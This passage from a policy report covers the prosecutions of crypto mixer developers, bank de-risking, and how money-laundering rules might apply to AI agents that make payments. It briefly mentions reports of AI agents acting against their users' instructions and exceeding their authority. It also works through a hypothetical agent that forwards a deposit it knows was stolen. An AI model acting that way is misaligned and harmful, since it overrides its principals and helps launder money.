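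The court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that owners can keep other people out. Nobody could stop anyone else from using the pools, so nobody owned them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that the pools were contracts or services. A contract needs at least two parties, and the pools were tools that people might use to provide a service, not services themselves.

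*Van Loon* applies a strict test of control and protects only programs that nobody can change. It doesn't decide whether the people who launched Tornado Cash broke the law. Roman Semenov, one of its founders, stayed on the sanctions list after OFAC removed the mixer. The decision also interprets only the sanctions statute, so it doesn't settle who must carry out customer due diligence.

### The prosecution of Tornado Cash's developers

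In August 2023, federal prosecutors in New York charged Semenov and another founder, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. US authorities had not arrested Semenov when Storm went on trial in July 2025.

Prosecutors argued that the founders ran a business around the pools. The founders paid for the website that most people used to reach the pools, promoted the service and profited from a related crypto token, which prosecutors said had earned Storm more than $12 million. In 2022 the founders made the website block sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors said the founders knew this was easy to evade, because a user could move coins to a new address first. Storm's lawyers replied that the founders never held users' coins and couldn't stop criminals from using the pools.

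Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that a person can transmit money without controlling it. Control matters much more in FinCEN's 2019 guidance, at least for wallet providers. A developer who relied on the guidance could therefore be outside FinCEN's rules and still face a criminal charge.

The jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge in August 2025. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that the jury couldn't agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Prosecutors had already dropped their allegation that Storm failed to register the business. The remaining allegation was that he had conspired to transmit money while knowing that some of it came from crime, so the conviction depended on his knowledge.

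The conviction isn't final. Storm has asked Failla for an acquittal, which she can grant only if she finds the prosecution's evidence legally insufficient, as The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* explains. She hadn't ruled by late August 2026, when she moved the retrial on the other two charges to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, says the existing conviction carries up to five years in prison and that sentencing may wait until after the retrial.

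The group told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code other people misuse. That is an exaggeration, because prosecutors had to prove that Storm knew about the criminal money, and they relied heavily on what the founders did after writing the code. But anyone who maintains a popular financial program will eventually learn that some of its users are criminals. If that knowledge and routine maintenance were enough to convict, careful developers might stop fixing their software.

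A Dutch court was stricter with Alexey Pertsev, Tornado Cash's third main developer. In May 2024 it convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. The judges attributed what the pools did to the developers, who in their view had chosen to build a tool that concealed money well and did little to keep criminals out. On this reasoning, giving up control at launch is no defence, because developers are responsible for the launch itself.

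### Samourai Wallet

Samourai Wallet was a phone app for bitcoin with two privacy features. One mixed several users' coins in a single transaction, and the other inserted extra steps between sender and recipient. Users kept their own keys, but the company charged a fee and ran the server that organised the mixing.

The founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to operate a business that transmitted money they knew came from crime. They agreed to forfeit about $6.4 million in fees, and prosecutors dropped a more serious laundering charge. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. The following month, President Trump said he would look at a pardon for Rodriguez.

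The evidence that Rodriguez and Hill knew that criminals used the service was unusually direct. In a private message, Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had promoted the wallet on a forum for users of illegal online markets. Prosecutors said more than $237 million of criminal money had passed through the service.

The prosecution's weaker claim was that Samourai was a money transmitter. In 2025 the defence learned that, before the indictment, FinCEN staff had told prosecutors that the agency's guidance strongly suggested Samourai wasn't one, because it never had custody of users' funds. Prosecutors answered that this was the staff's informal opinion. Because the defendants pleaded guilty, no court had to decide the question.

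### An organisation without legal form

The Ooki DAO case is the only one of these in which a court held responsible an organisation that nobody had ever registered. A company called bZeroX built software for betting on crypto prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders transferred control of the software to the token holders of a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. One founder suggested that this would protect the project from regulators.

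The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, disagreed. In September 2022 it fined bZeroX and its two founders $250,000 and sued the DAO. The charges included running an unregistered trading business and, more relevant to due diligence, having no customer identification program. Because the DAO had no address, the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

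Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment against it. The court held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, because the Act's definition includes associations, and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The ruling depended on people acting together to control a business, but no defendant had challenged that argument.

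The CFTC counted token holders as members if they had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this would punish people for taking part in governance, even if they had voted for better compliance. Her objection is persuasive for someone with a few tokens who voted once, but much less so for the founders, who had run the business before the transfer and kept voting afterwards.

Token holders can also face private lawsuits. In November 2024, a federal judge in California allowed an investor's claim against Lido DAO to proceed on the theory that it was a general partnership. Partners are usually liable for a partnership's debts, so three investment firms that allegedly helped govern the DAO had to remain in the case.

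### Prosecutors change course and Congress stalls

In a memo on 7 April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to stop targeting exchanges, mixers and wallet providers for what their users did, or for regulatory violations they committed unknowingly. Prosecutors could still charge a business that knowingly ignored a licensing requirement. Blanche also closed the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team, which had helped prosecute Binance.

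In August 2025, about two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said the department wouldn't bring new charges of transmitting criminal money against the maker of truly decentralised software that only automated transfers between users, if the maker had neither custody nor control of the users' assets. Storm had just lost with a similar defence. The policy would have helped Samourai less, because the company's own server organised the mixing.

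These are policies, so a later attorney general can reverse them. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so a developer who relies on the policies in 2026 could face charges until 2031, two years into the next presidency. The policies also don't bind state prosecutors or foreign governments.

A statute would give developers more security. In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134. This general crypto bill includes protections for developers who never control customers' coins. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that it failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026. In mid-November, Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) was still discussing whether it could pass before January, when unfinished bills lapse. Crypto Valley Journal describes a narrower bill from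 February 2026 that would protect developers from criminal prosecution. Neither bill appears to have become law.

### Custody, control, knowledge and profit

| Case | Held users' coins? | Who was responsible | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, KuCoin, OKX | Yes | The companies and some executives | Custody and knowledge |
| *Van Loon* | No | Nobody; the court struck down the sanctions | Nobody could own or control the pools |
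| Storm | No | A founder, on one charge so far | Knowledge, and running a service around the pools |
| Pertsev | No | A developer, subject to appeal | Designing and launching the mixer |
| Samourai Wallet | No | Both founders | Knowledge, and running the server |
| Ooki DAO | No | The DAO, the company and its founders | Control through voting |

Prosecutors could more easily bring a case against people who had custody, but the founders of Tornado Cash and Samourai faced prison even though they never held the coins. In both cases prosecutors had evidence of knowledge and of a continuing business, so we can't infer from either what would happen to a programmer who only published code.

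Profit alone was never enough to hold someone responsible, but it helped show that they were running a business and hadn't just written software. FATF uses profit the same way in its test for control of a decentralised service.

### Applying the cases to AI agents

None of these courts considered an AI agent, so what follows is inference.

The cases add almost nothing for the *card agent*, because a bank already has to identify the consumer. The Binance settlement is a close match for the *custodial agent*. The exchange is responsible for knowing the company behind the account, even if software places every order, and it can't safely rely on an agent platform it has never examined to identify that company.

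*Van Loon* gives a *self-keyed agent* little protection. Its operator can change the program, switch it off or take the money, so someone owns it in the ordinary sense. OFAC could probably still sanction the agent's wallet if a foreign person had an interest in the coins. The operator isn't a money transmitter if the agent only buys data for them. But if the agent moves money for strangers and the operator knows some of it is stolen, the operator's position starts to resemble Samourai's.

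The people who publish a framework such as OpenClaw are much less likely to be held liable than a company would be if it hosted agents, advertised them to criminals and took a fee on every transfer, even if the company's customers held all the keys. The publishers supply a general tool, don't take a share of each payment and usually don't know what a particular agent is buying.

The precedents conflict over an *ownerless agent*. Under the reasoning in *Van Loon*, a program that nobody can change may not be property that OFAC can block. The coins in its wallet look more like property, but the government would still have to identify a foreign person with an interest in them. The Dutch court would probably hold whoever launched the program responsible. An American prosecutor would need proof of what that person knew, and might have little if the person abandoned the agent on the day it launched.

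Knowledge could become the hardest thing to prove in cases involving AI agents. Suppose a principal tells an agent to earn money by processing payments, and the agent's records show that it identified a deposit as stolen and forwarded it anyway. The agent isn't a person, so its records don't establish a guilty mind. Prosecutors would have to show that the principal read them or deliberately avoided reading them. If the principal's business was required to carry out checks, FinCEN would have an easier task in a civil case, because it needs to show only reckless disregard. Running thousands of payments through an agent without looking at its records might well qualify.

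No such case has reached court, which isn't surprising because genuine payments by AI agents are still tiny and investigations into the exchanges took years. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still classed AI-powered rogue smart contracts as a future risk.

### Was somebody always responsible?

The cases could be read as good news for accountability, because investigators nearly always found a person who had built, run or profited from the service, however decentralised it was said to be. Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash both had founders, although Tornado Cash's pools ran automatically. An AI agent described as autonomous may likewise have someone who pays for the server and collects the money.

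Bitcoin Fog is better evidence than Binance that investigators can identify a hidden operator, because Binance's chief executive was already famous. Bitcoin Fog's operator ran the mixer anonymously for about ten years. Investigators traced the payment for its web domain through a series of accounts, including one at an early exchange, to Roman Sterlingov. He denied being the operator, but a jury convicted him in 2024 and the judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026, finding the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable. The tracing worked because an old payment led to an account with a name on it. If the operator of an agent that holds its own keys had never used such an account, investigators would have less evidence to trace.

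But prosecutors need someone to charge, so court records leave out services whose operators were never identified. If investigators identified the operators of 20 criminal services out of 100 and charged them all, every case in the records would have a responsible person, and the other 80 services wouldn't appear. The defendants here were also unusually easy to find. Storm and Pertsev worked on Tornado Cash under their own names, and the exchanges had offices, employees and bank accounts.

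In other kinds of lawsuit, too, there is sometimes no identifiable person to hold responsible. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, investors who had bought scam tokens sued the company behind Uniswap, a decentralised exchange, because they couldn't find the people who had issued the tokens. Failla, who later presided over Storm's trial, dismissed the federal claims in 2023. She wrote that the investors had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". In 2025, an appeals court upheld her dismissal of the federal claims.

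A fairer test would start with a list of suspect services, made before anyone knew who ran them, and count how many of their operators investigators later named. Treasury's sanctions on three mixers in 2022 and 2023 (Blender, Tornado Cash and Sinbad) provide a very small list of this kind. By January 2025, prosecutors had named alleged operators of all three, although not all were in custody. But European police announced no arrests when they seized the servers of another service, Cryptomixer, and more than €25 million in bitcoin in November 2025.

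Three out of three is encouraging, but the Treasury chose mixers that had handled money for North Korean hackers, and several agencies spent years on them. Nobody is likely to make that effort for a self-keyed agent that spends a few hundred dollars a month. If a launderer split the same business among ten thousand such agents, investigators would first have to work out that the agents were connected.

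## Why banks refuse whole classes of customer

Money transfer firms, charities that work in war zones and crypto exchanges have lost bank accounts because of the kind of customer they are. Regulators call this de-risking. The U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) defines it as ending or restricting relationships "indiscriminately with broad categories of customers" instead of analysing and managing the risks of each one. In autumn 2026, several large US banks began blocking outside AI agents from their customers' accounts without examining each one. The reasons they gave had little to do with money laundering, so earlier de-risking is only a partial guide to how banks will treat agents.

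Refusing a single customer is often right. Recommendation 10 bars a bank from opening an account for a company that won't say who owns it. Political "debanking" is the separate complaint that a bank dropped someone because it disliked their views or their lawful business. A customer who loses an account often can't tell why, because a bank isn't allowed to reveal that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, and many banks give no reasons. A charity may blame politics when the bank was worried about a payment to Syria, or anti-money-laundering rules when the bank was losing money on the account.

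### When an account is worth keeping

A bank that cares only about profit keeps an account if

*R* > *C* + *p* × *L*

*R* is the revenue the bank expects from the account in a year, and *C* is the cost of checking and monitoring the customer. *p* is the chance that the account leads to a penalty that year, and *L* is the penalty plus legal fees and lost business.

The table applies this to an invented small business. In the second column the business has given an AI agent access to its account, and in the third the agent also has a know-your-agent credential.

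| | No AI agent | AI agent | AI agent with credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (*R*) | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Cost of checks (*C*) | $150 | $390 | $210 |
| Chance of a penalty (*p*) | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Size of penalty (*L*) | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected penalty (*p* × *L*) | $100 | $200 | $150 |
| Left for the bank | $150 | −$190 | $40 |

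The agent pays in bursts, which sets off eight extra alerts a year. Each costs $30 in analyst time to check, adding $240 a year. The chance of a penalty doubles because the bank is less sure who is giving the orders. The business is as honest as before, but the bank now loses money on it.

A credential mainly reduces the cost of checks. The bank can recognise the agent and see its limits, so only two of the eight alerts need an analyst. The credential lowers the chance of a penalty only if supervisors accept it as evidence that the bank did its job, and no anti-money-laundering law currently requires them to. If supervisors ignored the credential, the expected penalty would stay at $200, total costs would be $410, and the bank would still close the account.

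Refusing every business that uses an agent costs the bank less than reviewing each one and keeping the safe ones. If a thorough review cost $250, the bank would need 20 months of ordinary profit from that customer to recover it. The bank also pays the whole penalty if it accepts a money launderer, but if it turns away an honest business, that business bears most of the loss. Banks therefore have a reason to refuse more customers than would be best for the public.

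Banks are especially likely to refuse small classes of customer because they can spread the fixed costs of compliance over fewer accounts. A specialist compliance team that costs $500,000 a year adds $500 per customer if the bank has 1,000 customers of that kind, but $5 if it has 100,000.

### The decline in correspondent banking

The longest data series on de-risking covers banks that lose their accounts at other banks. A correspondent bank holds an account for a bank abroad and makes payments on its behalf. A bank in Fiji, for example, needs a correspondent to send US dollars. If its correspondent closes the account and the bank can't find another, all its customers will have more trouble paying people overseas.

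The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), counts correspondents using the messages that banks exchange over the Swift network. It counts a bank once for each pair of countries between which the bank sent or received messages. CPMI (2023) found declines in every region:

| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Change in 2022 alone |
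|---|---|---|
| Americas outside Northern America | −47.1% | −5.9% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −4.9% |
| Africa | −34.2% | −4.2% |
| Europe outside Eastern Europe | −34.2% | −3.3% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −2.8% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −1.7% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −2.3% |

Small island economies lost the largest share of their correspondent banks, with declines of 52% in the Caribbean and 63% in Melanesia, which includes Fiji. Banks in the average Melanesian country had direct links with 59 other countries in 2011, but only 29 by 2022. CPMI ended its annual review with the 2022 data, and a BIS speech in November 2025 still relied on that series, so it is unclear how far the decline has continued.

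These figures don't show how much of the decline is de-risking. ABA Banking Journal reports that the number of correspondent relationships fell by 15.5% between 2011 and 2017 while the volume and value of Swift payments rose. CPMI's data show the same pattern in some countries, such as Armenia, which lost 21% of its foreign correspondents by 2022 while its payments more than tripled in number. Banks may have moved more payments through fewer partners to save money. In Afghanistan, where correspondents fell by 66% and payments by 93%, war and sanctions are the more obvious explanation.

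Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks* describes a study by Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, who found that almost every country had lost correspondents, with larger losses where governance and controls on illicit money were weak. This suggests that crime risk matters. But in its commentary on the 2019 data, BIS notes that most of the territories with the steepest declines were small island states and dependencies with very low transparency scores. A bank earns little from a small island and may also think it risky, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the decline is due to low revenue and how much to the expected cost of a penalty.

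The best evidence on trade comes from *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023). The study uses confidential records of correspondent banks that cut off local banks in emerging Europe because of stricter enforcement of financial crime rules, and matches these records to export data for firms in four countries. After a local bank lost its correspondents, its business customers exported less, and some stopped exporting. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, and they also cut jobs. The study compares customers of affected and unaffected banks, so a general fall in trade can't explain the result.

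Official lists have a smaller effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that a country received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments after FATF added it to its list of countries with weak controls, but the number of payments it sent didn't change.

For remittances, the money that migrants send home, the evidence of harm is more mixed. The World Bank surveyed 82 money transfer companies in 2015 for the G20 group of large economies, and 28% of the main operators said they could no longer get banking services. But the average cost of sending a remittance fell from about 9% to about 6% of the amount sent between 2011 and 2022, according to World Bank price data. Cheaper digital services probably explain much of that fall, and the average may hide higher prices on routes where transfer companies lost their banks.

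### Profit, regulation and other causes

In another 2015 survey, the World Bank asked 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller banks about correspondent relationships. About half of the authorities and smaller banks reported a decline, as did 75% of the large banks, which are usually the ones that end relationships. The banks gave both commercial and regulatory reasons. They know their own motives but have an interest in blaming regulation.

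U.S. Treasury (2023) consulted more than three dozen organisations, including banks, charities and regulators, and concluded that profitability was the main factor in de-risking. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Treasury's idea of profitability includes the cost of compliance procedures that match a customer's risk, so anti-money-laundering rules could still be a major cause. In the inequality above, profitability would cover both *R* and *C*, so the finding doesn't show which of them changed.

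Davis Polk criticises Treasury for not fully acknowledging the role of "soaring compliance costs". Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* makes a similar complaint and points out that Treasury claimed limited power over banks' business decisions while listing many things government could do. Both criticisms seem right. Treasury identified smaller money transfer businesses, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments as the groups that suffer most. All three bring in little revenue and are expensive to check, as the inequality would predict.

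In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of banks near the Mexican border, where many businesses handle a lot of cash. An estimated 80% of the banks had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted closer anti-money-laundering oversight. This relies on the banks' own explanations, but it shows that supervisors' attention can itself be a reason to refuse a customer.

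The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, received more than 300 responses when it asked about de-risking in 2020. In a 2022 opinion it reported cases across the EU affecting asylum seekers, charities and payment firms. Some banks found the risks too high, others lacked the expertise to judge them, and others thought the checks cost too much. People and organisations that have lost accounts are more likely to respond, so the responses are better evidence of why banks de-risk than of how often they do.

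British data show that counts of account closures alone reveal little about de-risking. FCA figures put closures at about 45,000 in 2016–17 and 343,000 in 2021–22, but these totals don't distinguish honest customers from criminals. In 2024, Parliament's Treasury Committee published figures from major banks showing that they had closed about 142,000 small-business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. The banks attributed just over 4,000 of these closures to "risk appetite", the category most likely to contain de-risking. Some de-risking may also be recorded under financial crime, and many of the other closed accounts were inactive.

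In 2023, after the politician Nigel Farage lost an account at the private bank Coutts, the FCA asked firms whether they had closed accounts because of customers' political views. No firm reported doing so mainly for that reason in the year to June 2023, but the FCA was relying on what firms told it and said it needed to check further. Since April 2026, British banks have generally had to give new customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account, although they can withhold reasons in some criminal cases. This should eventually make it easier to measure why banks close accounts.

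### Crypto firms and their banks

Crypto companies say that US regulators pressured banks to drop them in 2022 and 2023. The main documents on this are letters from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The FDIC's inspector general revealed in October 2023 that the agency had asked some banks to pause crypto activities. Coinbase then obtained about two dozen of the letters through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

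In February 2025, the FDIC released 175 more documents about its supervision of banks that were involved in crypto or wanted to be. Travis Hill, its acting chairman, said banks' requests had been "almost universally met with resistance". Some banks had waited months for an answer, and supervisors had told others to stop their crypto activity or not expand it.

The letters prove that the FDIC discouraged banks from crypto. They are weaker evidence that it told banks to close crypto companies' accounts, because many concern services a bank wanted to offer, such as letting its customers buy bitcoin. Still, a banker who read one could reasonably have concluded that a crypto exchange would be an unwelcome customer.

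Bankers had other reasons to expect trouble in the same period, including the penalties on Binance and other exchanges. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in March 2023 the industry lost two of its main banks when Silvergate wound itself up and regulators closed Signature.

The Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body, surveyed 160 crypto hedge funds in 2024, and 120 reported trouble getting or expanding banking services in the previous three years. None of 20 funds that invested in other assets reported any. The comparison group makes the survey more useful, but it is small, and the survey can't establish whether regulators or the banks' own judgement caused the problem.

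President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, told regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise banks and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported in preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries, including crypto, firearms, tobacco and oil, between 2020 and 2023. The banks had often cited financial crime as the reason for restricting crypto.

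The OCC relied on the banks' written policies, which are good evidence that banks treated some industries as a class. But some of the policies only required a senior manager to approve the customer, and the OCC didn't report how many customers the banks had refused. The OCC was also carrying out an order based on the assumption that the practice was widespread.

### How US banks treat AI agents

Meta released Muse, an AI personal assistant, in September 2026. Some bank customers have given AI agents their usernames and passwords, and by late November most of the largest US banks had responded:

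| Firm | Policy on outside AI agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't let third parties log in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an agent in bears the losses |
| Citi | Doesn't let agents log in or make transactions; allows some approved data services to read account information |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits and wants a human to approve payments |
| Wells Fargo | May treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, and may block agents |
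| PNC | Restricts unauthorised transfers and payments by AI |
| Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab | Block agents they haven't authorised |

These details come from four articles that partly repeat other outlets' reporting: Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*; Dunya News (2026), *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*; The Korea Daily (2026), *AI Banking Liability*; and Colliander (2026), *Bankerna*. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said it was "not many". Newspaper reports that agents had acted against their users' instructions sped up the debate, but Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, notes that the blocks began about a week before those reports and that nobody had verified the most alarming claims.

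Wells Fargo's policy is the best documented. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The change took effect on 24 November. According to Colliander, customers are responsible even if the agent exceeds its instructions. They must also cancel the agent's access in time, keep proof of the cancellation and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and cancel access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see this. A credential with a public revocation list would solve that problem.

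The previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already made customers responsible for whatever an authorised representative did, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". But it defined a representative as "a person", so it was unclear whether software counted. The new terms remove that doubt in disputes over who bears a loss. The older version also let a customer give a human delegate a separate login and choose whether it allowed payments or only viewing. Banks could admit AI agents safely with a similar login, which would let them identify the agent's payments and cancel its access directly.

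Colliander also reports that Wells Fargo disclaims any duty to check an agent's authority or monitor its transactions. Customers can agree to this, but their agreement doesn't remove the bank's duty to the government to monitor accounts for suspicious activity. If an agent launders money through a customer's account, the terms may help the bank recover its losses from the customer, but they give it no defence against FinCEN.

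Federal law may limit these terms. Under Regulation E, a consumer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card is usually liable for no more than $50 of unauthorised transfers. This protection doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave access to, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect lawsuits.

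Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, according to Albu, but they have been less comfortable with the liability terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that they are examining whether banks are unfairly holding customers responsible. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining the same issue. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, would rather have AI developers pay for the accidents.

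### Are banks de-risking AI agents?

The banks have restricted a broad category without judging each member's risk, which fits much of Treasury's definition. But they kept the customers and blocked only a method of access. Banks mention liability, security and control over logins. None of the reports gives money laundering as the reason, and none describes a bank closing someone's account because they used an AI agent.

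Banks could also lose deposits. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that AI assistants could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined profits.

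Suppose the bank in the earlier calculation earned $300 of its $400 in revenue by lending out the business's idle balance of $10,000, and the AI agent moved that balance elsewhere. Revenue would fall to $100, which wouldn't cover even the $250 that an ordinary customer costs. The bank would lose money even if a credential proved whose agent it was. Its most profitable choice would be to block the agent and keep the customer.

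Deposits don't seem to be the banks' only reason, since they would have little cause to block agents that only pay bills. Beliūnas also reports that some of the blocking banks are helping to design an official way in for Meta's assistant, which would be strange if they only wanted to protect deposits. Their concern about shared passwords is probably genuine, though it also serves their interest in keeping deposits.

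Whether the bans affect an agent depends on how it pays. A card agent doesn't need to log in to a bank, and Visa and Mastercard run programmes to approve such agents. A bank may therefore refuse an agent that logs in with the customer's password but accept a card payment from the same agent. Crypto exchanges issue keys for software access, so the custodial agent is less likely to meet a ban on software. However, an exchange that loses its own bank may be unable to pay out dollars. The self-keyed agent needs no bank until its operator wants to turn coins into ordinary money. Other businesses have also set limits. The Korea Daily reports that Amazon blocked purchases through Muse and that United Airlines plans to restrict ticket purchases by AI.

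Past de-risking suggests that agents' principals will have the most trouble if they are small, new or foreign, since those customers bring in little revenue and cost more to check. But whereas money transfer firms and charities will always be a small share of a bank's customers, customers of every kind could come to use AI agents. Banks could then spread the cost of learning to monitor agents over many accounts, and a bank that refused agents would lose ordinary customers to its competitors.

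### The risk-based approach

FATF's answer to de-risking is the risk-based approach, which also allows simpler checks on safer customers. FATF has said since 2014 that banks should end relationships case by case, when they can't manage a customer's risk, rather than drop whole classes of customers. Treasury also describes de-risking as inconsistent with the risk-based approach, in a passage that MSB Association's *AMLA Department of the Treasury's De-Risking Strategy* (2023) reproduces.

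However, neither FATF nor Treasury makes it expensive for a bank to refuse a customer. A supervisor can fine a bank for accepting a launderer but will rarely punish it for turning away an honest money transfer firm. A bank that follows the inequality has no reason to accept the customers it now refuses unless its costs or its chance of a penalty fall.

FATF tried to reduce those costs in February 2025. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are lower, and measures should be "proportionate" to the risk. Supervisors should also look out for firms that do more than the risk justifies. FATF stopped treating remote customers as a sign of higher risk where the firm has suitable safeguards, and in June 2025 it published new guidance on financial inclusion. The change for remote customers could help companies that open accounts online and run them through AI agents. But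 it concerns how a firm deals with its customer, so it doesn't settle whether a payment by the customer's agent is riskier than one by the customer.

Under the European Banking Authority's 2023 guidelines, a bank should consider closer monitoring or an account with fewer features before refusing a customer. A limited account would suit an AI agent well. For example, the bank could allow the agent to pay ten approved suppliers up to $500 a month each and block everything else, which would limit both the monitoring work and the damage from a mistake.

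The approach has a poor record so far. FATF made it central to its standards in 2012, and the number of correspondents fell in every region in every year from then until 2022, according to CPMI's data. Firms also don't seem to adjust well to risk, as experiments by Findley and colleagues with company-formation providers suggested. The 2025 changes may do better, but countries have to put them into law first, and banks will wait to see whether examiners accept simpler checks.

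The United States is considering ways to make checks cheaper. Nicodemus (2023) reports that Treasury recommended rules that would supervise banks' programmes according to risk and might take financial inclusion into account. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds for reports on suspicious and cash transactions, with credit for how long a bank has known the customer. This would lower the cost of keeping an established business as a customer when it starts using an AI agent. It would give no credit to a new company that uses an agent from its first day, which is the customer banks are most likely to refuse.

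## Whether the rules constrain agents or push them elsewhere

When a bank or exchange refuses to deal with an AI agent, the agent's principal can give up, switch to a route with identity checks (such as a card token), or give the agent an unhosted wallet. Rules constrain an activity if they make it stop, shrink or become traceable to a person, and displace it if it continues where no firm has to check who is paying. Most rules probably do some of both.

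Suppose AI agents make 1,000 payments a day from exchange accounts, and a new rule makes exchanges verify who runs each agent. Afterward, 400 payments still go through exchanges, 300 stop, and 300 move to unhosted wallets. The rule has constrained the 400 that became traceable and the 300 that stopped, and displaced the other 300. A supervisor who saw only the exchanges' figures would report a 60% fall and might call the rule a success. Even the complete totals could mislead, because the 300 displaced payments might include nearly all the criminal ones.

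To tell the two effects apart, a researcher needs volumes on both routes before and after the rule, a comparison group that the rule didn't affect, and some sign of whether the same people moved. Data on unhosted wallets are the hardest to get. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect figures on direct transfers between users. FATF has tried to measure these transfers, but the data from different companies varied too much for it to give a definitive total.

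### The argument that checks only move activity

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI agent can hold its own keys, so it doesn't need an account.
2. It can buy what it needs with crypto, so it doesn't need bank money.
3. Moving from a checked route to an unchecked one costs little.

If all three are true, strict checks mostly inconvenience honest principals and send everyone else to unhosted wallets.

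FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (March 2026) explains that anti-money-laundering duties generally fall on intermediaries, not individuals, so a principal breaks no due diligence rule by giving an agent its own wallet. But the wallet starts empty, and the coins used to fund it often come from an exchange that does have these duties.

Rules for exchanges can also push payments out of the exchanges' view. FATF reports that Singapore expects crypto firms to take measures such as allowing transfers only to a customer's own wallets. Under that limit, a company using a custodial agent to pay a supplier's unhosted wallet would have to withdraw the coins to its own wallet and pay from there. The exchange would still know its customer but would no longer see the supplier.

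The second premise is only partly true. FATF describes buyers who paid for prohibited goods in stablecoins without ever converting them to bank money. North Korean organisations, for example, have used Tether's USDT, the largest dollar stablecoin, in deals for military equipment and copper. But FATF found little data on ordinary purchases, and it cites an analysis by the European Systemic Risk Board, which doubts that people use stablecoins for payments as much as the volumes suggest. An AI agent needs much less than a person does, mainly data, computing and access to a model, and some sellers of each accept stablecoins. But its principal may want to spend the profits on ordinary expenses such as rent. So the premise holds better for an agent's running costs than for its profits.

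The third premise is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested versions of it on people.

### What happened to Tornado Cash

The sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash, which lasted from August 2022 to March 2025, are the closest thing to an experiment. The mixer's programs kept running throughout, so any fall in use came from the choices of users and the companies around them. Sanctions are much harsher than an identification requirement, so the case probably overstates how many people ordinary checks would deter.

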